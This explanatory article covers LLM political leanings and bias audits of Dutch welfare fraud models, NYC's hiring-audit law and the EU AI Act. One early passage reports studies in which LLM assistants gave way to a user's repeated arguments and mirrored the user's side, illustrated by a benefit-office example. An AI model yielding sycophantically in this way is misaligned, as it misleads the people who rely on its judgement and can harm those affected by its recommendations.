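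LLMs' political leanings are moderately consistent across issues. On the Swiss questionnaire, they stood significantly to the left in nine of 13 policy areas, but not on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media. Barmettler also cites a 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues, who found left-leaning answers on welfare and the environment and right-leaning ones on law and order. By default, about 70% of Gemma 3 27B's answers pointed towards the libertarian left, where chance would give 50%. This lean was weaker than when Debevc and colleagues told the model to play a left-wing libertarian, which produced figures of 84% on economic questions and 94% on social ones.

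The evidence that LLMs favour one side is mixed. The parliamentary study measured how a model's support for motions changed when a party was named as their source. If a model backs 60 of 100 anonymous motions but only 52 when they are attributed to a party, that party's score is -8. Most models gave right-wing parties the clearest negative scores. But Llama 2 tended to become more supportive whichever party was named, and Mistral's small model became less supportive of motions attributed to nearly every Norwegian party. The larger models in Civelli's study did favour the side they were assigned, but they did so because of the prompt, and a different prompt would have reversed the effect.

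LLMs look least like ideologues in how they respond to contrary arguments. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had another LLM play a user who discussed 38 topics with 13 assistants, in Brazilian Portuguese and over five turns each. Sometimes the user supported a claim, sometimes it opposed the claim, and sometimes it was undecided. When the user asked directly for an opinion, the median assistant ended up mirroring the user's side on 50% of topics. When the user argued its case without asking for an opinion, the figure was 79%. (The paper describes this as an increase of two to three times, but the medians give a factor of about 1.6.)

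By contrast, Kabir and colleagues, whom Barmettler cites, report that models kept their original position on up to 95% of topics when pressed with arguments. Neither result settles whether LLMs apply a stricter standard to evidence from one side. Testing that would require the experiment described earlier, which uses two opposing studies.

Many of these assistants gave way to arguments from both sides, unlike a motivated partisan, who resists arguments from one side and welcomes those from the other. This would be a problem in a benefit office, where an LLM that gave way so easily could recommend stopping a family's payments because an official kept insisting on it, then recommend restoring them once the family's lawyer had argued for long enough.

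## What did audits with full access to welfare fraud models find?

Auditors with full access to European welfare fraud models found skews against migrants, women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch. They also found that a skew could return after it was corrected in the training data, and that much of the harm came from what officials did after a model flagged someone. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands.

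### One missing receipt, a whole year's money

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can get part of the cost back. The tax office paid this allowance in advance, based on the parents' own estimate and with few checks, and asked for proof later. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, describes the tax office's approach as "all or nothing". Parents who could not document their childcare hours or their own contribution had to repay the entire year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. Some families had received about €30,000 a year, and demands could go back five years. The highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

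If a family received €10,000 and cannot document €300 of its own contribution, a proportionate rule might cost it a few hundred euros. An all-or-nothing rule would cost it the full €10,000, or €50,000 if the same gap occurred five years in a row.

Comparing false positive rates would not reveal this harm. The tax office trained its risk model on correct and incorrect applications, and this family's paperwork was incorrect, so a flag would count as a true positive.

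### What the model did and what people did by hand

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report on the tax office's use of nationality. Since 2013 the tax office had used a risk model that compared each childcare benefit application with earlier ones on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. According to one employee, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. They could hold up the payment and ask for documents, but they could not see why the model had picked a case.

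One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of benefits said that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk, though never enough to produce a high score by itself. Nationality is somewhat relevant, because foreigners need lawful residence to qualify. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it did not distinguish between foreigners who were entitled to the allowance and those who were not. The regulator found the indicator for Dutch nationality unnecessary and discriminatory. The tax office had already dropped it in October 2018, because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

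The model did not use dual nationality and counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. Later accounts are often imprecise about this. For example, in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), the AI professor Sennay Ghebreab says that "(dual) nationality" helped determine who counted as high risk. The regulator's evidence suggests that dual nationality was instead used in searches that staff ran by hand.

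Many of those searches were for CAF, an anti-fraud team set up in 2013 to look for organisers of fraud, such as dishonest childminding agencies. In January 2014, a tip about false deductions on the tax returns of 120 to 150 people led staff to search for every Ghanaian national who had claimed a benefit. The search returned 6,047 people who had applied for childcare allowance. The regulator could not work out why a tip about so few people had led to such a broad search. The staff's own analysis found no clear link between abuse and nationality.

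In the CAF-11 case, the team investigated a childminding agency, and the tax office unlawfully stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents. The team had assumed that 80% of the parents were "bad" and 20% "good", but it eventually found no fraud. Even if the 80% assumption had been right, the formula for thresholds implies that stopping everyone's allowances would make sense only if wronging an innocent family were less than four times as bad as missing a fraudulent one.

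In a debate about biased algorithms hosted by The Correspondent, the journalist Jesse Frederik raised CAF-11 and said, "That wasn't algorithmic, just human bias." The records mostly support him. According to the tax office, staff sometimes looked up risk scores to add detail to a tip, but did not use them to choose CAF cases. Christiaan van Veen, who had worked on a United Nations report about digital welfare, replied that one prejudiced official can do little harm compared with a system that vets 63,000 people, as an earlier Dutch project had done with water bills. His argument works well for officials who handle one case at a time, but less well for CAF-11, where officials applied a rule of thumb to whole groups of families at once.

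The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), concluded that the tax office, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. It left the use of nationality in risk profiles to the regulator. The Venice Commission cites a further finding that the tax office deemed 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019, and that 94% of these labels were unjustified. The government resigned in January 2021. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million that November, in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). It imposed another fine of €3.7 million the next year for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

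Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that racial profiling was part of the model's design, and that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused as a result. The nationality indicator supports the first claim, but the second blames the model too much, because neither the group investigations nor the repayment rule required a model.

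### Taking Rotterdam's model apart

Journalists lacked the regulator's power to demand documents from the tax office and had to request what they needed. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a nonprofit newsroom that worked with the magazine Wired, made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam handed over a trained model and its code. The city refused to release the training data, but it had accidentally included the data in the source code of a page of charts.

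About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 the city ranked them with a fraud model it had built with the consultancy Accenture, and investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-ranked each year. Some had to show bank statements, and investigators counted toothbrushes in others' homes. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions, even of a person's appearance. The model passed these through 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each, with every tree correcting the errors of the ones before it.

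Because the journalists had the model file, they could run a paired-input test on everyone in the data at once. To isolate the effect of sex, they made two copies of the data, turned everyone into a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both. They counted a person as flagged if the score would have fallen in the top tenth of the original data. They tested combinations of traits in the same way:

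| Simulated claimants | Compared with | How much more often the model flagged them |
|---|---|---|
| People with poor Dutch | The same people with good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Women | The same people as men | 1.25 times |
| Mothers with money problems | Men with the opposite traits | almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | more than 5 times |

Some of these simulated people are unlikely to exist, such as a claimant over 60 with a small child. Braun and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on artificial data that resembled the real records, with mostly similar results. One difference was that the model flagged men slightly more often than women in the artificial data, even though changing a record from male to female raised its score. An outcome audit would have found a skew against men, while a paired-input test would have found a skew against women. Both findings would have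 been correct, because the men had other traits that raised their scores.

Age affected the model's scores more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. Some of the files came from anonymous tips and from campaigns against particular groups, so the model learned from earlier investigators' suspicions as well as from what they found.

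The model also performed poorly. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks had found some breach of the rules in 21% of cases. If "accurate" refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, 1,000 investigations using the model would uncover about 315 breaches instead of 210, and the other 685 people would be investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the improvement is modest for a model that uses 315 facts about every claimant.

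Even in this audit, the city withheld the labels, which record whether each person in the training data had broken the rules. Without them, Braun and colleagues could show that being a woman raised the score, but could not tell whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. Rotterdam could have checked, but it confirmed that it had not used the test for over-represented groups included in its code.

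Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021, before the 2023 investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published in MIT Technology Review, incorrectly credits the investigation with stopping it. A Wired story republished by the Pulitzer Center links the pause to external auditors, who had warned about biased data and found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The city changed its selection of inputs four times before it gave up on the model.

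### Amsterdam does it by the book

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check to take over from caseworkers in deciding which new welfare applications need investigating. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt by catching errors early, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

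The model's 15 inputs did not include sex, age or nationality, and its designers chose a type of algorithm whose workings people can follow. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the plan. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes three different employees who had to check a flagged application, investigate it and decide on it. Only the Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients, objected. The city removed some inputs at the council's request, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

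The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then tested it on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
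| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row makes the model look harsher on Dutch applicants, and the others make it look harsher on non-Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. That is a reasonable aim, but the second row makes the skew look smaller than the third, which is the false positive rate. The model wrongly flags non-Dutch applicants 1.3 times as often as Dutch ones in the second row, and 1.7 times as often in the third. The ratios differ because only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of them could be false positives.

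The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Suppose the data contain 100 applications from people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 from people with Western nationalities, 40 of them with that label. A developer can count each of the 60 as 50/60 of a case and each of the 40 as 50/40, and adjust the weights of the remaining applications in the opposite direction. Half of each group then counts as worth investigating, so features that merely hint at nationality do little to improve the model's predictions.

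This worked on the test data, where the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not looked for.

### The skew changes direction

In 2023 Amsterdam ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was correct about as often, although it was supposed to flag fewer people and be correct more often. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more than foreigners, and women 22% more than men.

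Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half the training files were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the designers had balanced the model on a population quite different from the one it was used on. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the number of flags but not why the bias reversed.

Part of the reversal could also be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women. That is 22% more women than men, but *z* is only about 1.7, below the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. With numbers like these, the city could not have been confident whether or not the model was skewed against women.

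In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found to be skewed against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but repeatedly postponed it.

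These findings are public because Amsterdam ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers and returned the totals, which kept applicants' records private. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Still, this arrangement is a workable compromise for agencies that say privacy law prevents any outside audit.

### Systems that stayed closed

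The Dutch government disclosed far less about SyRI, a system that linked data on benefits and taxes to list possible fraudsters. It used SyRI only in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. When campaigners asked for the risk indicators, the ministry replied that publishing them would show lawbreakers which data to concentrate on, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*. The ministry also withheld the model from the judge. This secrecy prevented an audit, but the court still ruled in 2020 that SyRI breached human rights.

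Denmark is a case of partial access. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that one Danish model uses nationality to look for people who have moved abroad and kept their benefits, and that 90% of the cases it opens involve no fraud. This figure is weak evidence of a skew. If only 1% of recipients had secretly moved, a model that was right 10% of the time would be ten times better than chance. To judge the skew, an auditor would need separate error rates for Danes and foreigners, and Amnesty has asked Denmark to allow such audits. France's benefits agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own model for bias. Both countries were still using such models in 2025, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*

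In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination called for a halt to data-driven profiling by the government. Ghebreab, who co-chaired the group behind its report, says agencies are slow to register their systems, so nobody knows how often they profile people. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, the commission repeated the call in its final report.

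### Would better audits have been enough?

Paul de Koning, who managed Amsterdam's pilot, had a fair case for wanting about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city could have raised the threshold, collected enough applications to rule out chance, and checked for the skew against parents. A routine audit would catch Rotterdam's worst faults, such as the missing young people and the unused test. And if the alternative is a caseworker who is also skewed, a model has the advantage that its owner can measure its skew and try again.

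Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thought the project could not be fixed. His technical objection is that equal treatment of migrants as a whole does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular postcode, and each smaller group is harder to test. He also objects that the city should not judge people by predictions of this kind at all. Amsterdam's metric could not settle that second objection because it only compared how often each group was needlessly investigated, so a model that needlessly investigates 30% of every group passes just as well as one that needlessly investigates 3%.

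Comparing groups of claimants also doesn't show whether claimants are the right people to investigate. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* argues that these systems came out of a political climate that treats poor people and immigrants as suspects, and that fixing the algorithms doesn't change that climate. SyRI, the clearest example, ran only in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, so it could never have found mortgage fraud in a rich one, even if its error rates had been equal across groups.

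The state commission proposes checking people at random instead, or checking everyone where possible. Ghebreab says research shows that random sampling is at least as effective as profiling. Rotterdam's evaluation suggests that profiling finds more breaches, though only 105 more per 1,000 investigations. A city could reasonably accept missing those breaches so that young mothers with poor Dutch no longer face most of the suspicion. Random checks would also give the city an unbiased estimate of how common breaches are, though they would still target people who claim welfare.

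De Zwart asks why Amsterdam doesn't build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model could use much of the same data and make just as many mistakes, and an auditor could compare its error rates in the same way. A false positive would mean that someone gets a letter about money they don't qualify for.

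## Who carries out audits, and do the laws that require them work?

Developers, paid auditors, regulators and uninvited outsiders all audit decision systems, and their findings depend heavily on how much access they have. The laws that require audits have worked poorly so far. New York City passed the first such law for commercial hiring software, but few employers have published an audit under it, and readers can learn little from the published audits about how a particular employer's applicants fared. The EU has adopted broader requirements but postponed them.

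### Auditors and what they get to see

A developer auditing its own system can see everything about it, but also decides which questions to ask and whether to publish the answers. A paid auditor is more detached but depends on what the client provides. When the client is an employer that leases its software, the auditor rarely gets the vendor's code or training data, as Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*. A regulator can demand documents, which is how the Dutch data protection authority learned what the tax office's childcare model used. Outsiders choose their own questions but usually have the least information.

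Outsiders can still find a lot. The NGO Global Witness looked at who saw job adverts on Facebook when the advertiser had not targeted either sex. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that this way of delivering adverts was discriminatory, and France's equalities regulator agreed in October. Global Witness could measure the skew but could not see what the system was built to achieve. Meta, Facebook's owner, described that aim when it contested the French case, arguing that its algorithms simply try to reach the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine.

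The table sets out what each level of access allows:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Value judgements this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented cases and compare the answers | Which details of a person count, and roughly where the threshold lies |
| Decision records | Compare selection rates, and error rates if the records show what happened later | Which groups bear the mistakes |
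| The model | Read its features and settings, and rescore every case | What the designers allowed it to use |
| Documents and people | Read minutes, contracts and change logs, and interview staff | Who chose the target variable and threshold, and what they rejected |

The terms of access matter too. When pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its decision records, it gave up any right to edit, restrict or veto their research. But the researchers had to keep the company's secrets, and their access ended on December 31, 2025, so they may be unable to recheck the records if someone later objects to their findings.

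### Tracing a threshold to the person who chose it

A process audit examines how people designed a system as well as what it does. Suppose the invented city hired a contractor to install its fraud model, and an auditor wants to know who decided that a score of 25 should trigger a letter. She could work backwards:

1. Ask for the settings in force on the day a household got its letter, and the log of changes to them. The log shows that the contractor's engineer entered 25 during installation.
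2. Ask what the engineer was acting on, such as an email, a contract clause or the minutes of a meeting. An email from the benefit office requests "a setting that gives us about 800 letters".
3. Ask where that number came from. The office had money for 800 interviews.
4. Put the judgement to whoever set the budget. Does she agree that missing a fraud is three times as bad as freezing an honest household's payments?

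The engineer typed the number, but the person who fixed the interview budget chose it, quite possibly without ever seeing a score.

The target variable needs a similar search. The training code shows which column the model learned to predict, here "an investigator recorded fraud", and the project proposal normally states what the institution wanted, here less fraud. The auditor then asks who accepted that column as a substitute for the institution's goal, and which other columns were available. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want every audit of an important system to identify who selected the objective, what else they considered, which proxies they used and what would happen without automation. They also want public contracts to guarantee access to change logs, without which the auditor in the example could not complete the first step.

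The documents often don't exist, as Brauneis and Goodman found when they sent records requests to US agencies. An auditor can then report only that nobody wrote the judgement down, which is worth reporting. Good documentation is weaker evidence than it seems, because staff who expect an audit can write their minutes with the auditor in mind, and a threshold can be cruel even if it is carefully documented.

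### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. These duties fall on the employer, not the software vendor, and fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

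The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city leaves much of the rest to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose black applicants have a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using its tool without breaking the law. Other discrimination laws still apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The law also gives candidates little power. Employers need not offer them an alternative process, according to the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), although some summaries of the law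 mention a right to opt out.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It covers them only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. A supermarket that gives a model's score 40% of the weight, and the CV and a phone call 30% each, needs an audit. If it uses the same model but gives all three equal weight and never lets the score overrule the rest, it doesn't need one.

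### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other sectors may differ. The law was also only a few months old at the time.

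Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law. They may not have used such software, may have decided that their software fell outside the law's definition, or may have hidden the audit well. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of 26 companies that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

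In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and did not publish it. The researchers also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold poor results. A year of maximum fines for one violation comes to $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win much more.

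In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. That department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

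One test caller was advised to send the complaint to the employer it concerned, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI, sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.) The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations that nobody has reported, or to investigate fully the ones the Comptroller had found. It said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is not very reassuring because most of the test complaints failed to reach it.

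The department blamed a lack of resources, so money may have been part of the problem. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more staff, a larger budget and a new research division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and his priorities include algorithmic decisions, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he told the city in October that his approach to AI would emphasise enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. These changes suggest that enforcement could increase, though none of them is itself a fine for a missing audit.

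### What a published audit leaves out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The law permits many of the weaknesses they describe.

The city's guidance lets an employer rely on an audit that pools data from many employers, but only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers need not be hiring for the same type of position. Pooled results can pass the four-fifths rule while dozens of individual positions fail it, as happened in the pymetrics records. An employer that supplied 200 of the 50,000 applications in an audit could reject every black applicant and barely change the published ratio. Readers of the published audits often could not tell how much of the data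 came from the employer that posted them, and 62% of the audits did not identify the job.

The audits also leave out people whose race or sex the employer doesn't know, and the city does not let auditors infer it. In an example in the city's rule, a tool selects 170 of 390 black applicants and 412 of 797 white ones, so the impact ratio for black applicants is 0.84. Another 250 people have no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much missing data could change a ratio. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people are unclassified, the group's true selection rate must lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the city's example, the selection rate for black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 66%. Dividing by the known white rate of 52% gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27.

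These are extreme cases, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the method is applied to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the missing people resemble the known ones. Even 28% is high for an audit meant to determine whether a tool passes.

For tools that give scores, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and these are 16 men and four women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

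When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results were not evidence of how the tool behaves.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas the earlier study by Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios out of 386. Part of this gap arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios. A full audit reports 23 ratios, of which 20 can fall below 1. If each of those 20 had a nine in 386 chance of being below 0.8, more than a third of audits would contain at least one such ratio. Some of the low ratios will also be due to chance. In the city's example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women,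 which gives them a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may omit groups this small (under 2% of the data), which avoids false alarms but means that Indigenous applicants are often missing from the results.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act treats systems used in hiring, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. Their developers must look for bias in the data. Some organisations that use the systems must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. They must describe how they will use the system, identify the groups it could affect, assess the risks and arrange some form of redress. They are encouraged to involve those groups "where appropriate" but don't have to. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Ragnedda and Ruiu report that the EU has postponed them while it finishes the supporting standards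 and guidance.

One of those standards, prEN 18283, will say how developers should test for bias. A draft went out for public comment in October 2026. It acknowledges that a system cannot satisfy every fairness metric at once, as Napolitano explains, and makes the developer go through these steps:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify it.
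3. Decide how large an error to tolerate, before running any tests.
4. Record all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation.

The third step improves on New York's law. Amsterdam's welfare model looked harsher on Dutch applicants by some metrics and on foreigners by others, so a developer who chose the metric after seeing the results could have reported either result. A bias profile would also give a process auditor much of the information she needs, because it records which metric the developer picked and why.

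Under the draft, the developer still chooses how large a gap to tolerate. One company might accept two percentage points and another ten, and both could comply if they justified their choice. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends checking what happens to people in practice. Companies show the profile to the authorities, but not to the people subject to the system's decisions. Most high-risk systems also need no outside audit before they go into use, and a developer can declare that its system isn't high-risk. New York gave employers similar freedom, and researchers there still can't tell who is breaking the law.

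### An audit law without a federal backstop

Local Law 144 relies on other laws to punish what an audit reveals. As Wright and colleagues describe it, the idea was that publicity, the risk of federal enforcement and job seekers' choices would together push employers towards fairer tools.

Federal enforcement of civil rights law against automated discrimination has weakened since 2024. In April of that year, a group of agencies declared in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing civil rights law applied to automated systems, and listed skewed data and opaque models among the possible sources of discrimination. The EEOC had already published advice on how hiring software could lead to disparate impact. Since then, several federal agencies have ended disparate-impact enforcement, and the EEOC has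 moved to withdraw its guidelines.

New York's audits would continue after that withdrawal, because the city wrote the formula for the impact ratio into its own rule. Applicants can also still sue, and the city has its own human rights law. But an employer that publishes a bad ratio now has less to fear from a federal agency, and less reason to do anything about the ratio. The reduced fear might lead a few employers to publish audits they have kept hidden, but the weaker incentive to act on a bad ratio probably matters more to applicants.

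### Late, paid for and rehearsed

Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit which begins after an institution has fixed its objective may end up certifying an unfair policy. Their example is the American care-management tool that predicted cost instead of illness. (They overstate what a better target would have achieved, because the figure they quote comes from the simulation that relied on hindsight, not from the retrained model.)

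The example is even stronger than they make it. Black patients were about 12% of the patients in that study but 17.7% of those the tool put forward automatically. An audit of the kind New York requires would therefore have given white patients an impact ratio of roughly 0.65 and reported a skew against them, while black patients were missing out on care. The researchers who found the real problem also started after the objective was fixed, but they succeeded because they had health records to compare with the scores. An auditor can therefore challenge an objective after it is fixed if she has separate evidence about the goal, which an impact ratio does not provide.

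Another complaint is that the audited company pays the auditor. New York bars auditors who work for the employer or vendor, helped to build the tool or have a financial interest in either company. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and the client can pick one it expects to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues mention an auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. That auditor's published audits never included a failure, but clients could have withheld the failures, which makes this weaker evidence of leniency. Defenders of paid audits can fairly reply that accountants work under the same arrangement. The city might not have done the audits better either, since it failed to route its own phone calls correctly. Making employers file every audit with the city, as the study recommends, would at least stop them from replacing one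 unnoticed.

Vendors can also tune their tools to score well on an audit, which is fine if the audit is a good test. If the supermarket's vendor raised the impact ratio for black applicants from 0.70 to 0.80 by recommending more of them, five more of every 100 black applicants would get an interview. But if the vendor tunes its model on pooled or invented data, the ratio in the audit can improve while real applicants see no difference.

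There is little evidence that mandatory disclosure has changed behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Nobody knows whether applicants are better off as a result, because no law makes employers publish the biases of their human recruiters. Independent research has done more. The care-management vendor tested a better prediction target after outside researchers examined its tool, and two regulators ruled against Facebook after Global Witness counted who saw the adverts. In both cases the researchers chose what to measure and named a specific harm, whereas an employer in New York can publish everything the law requires without naming one.
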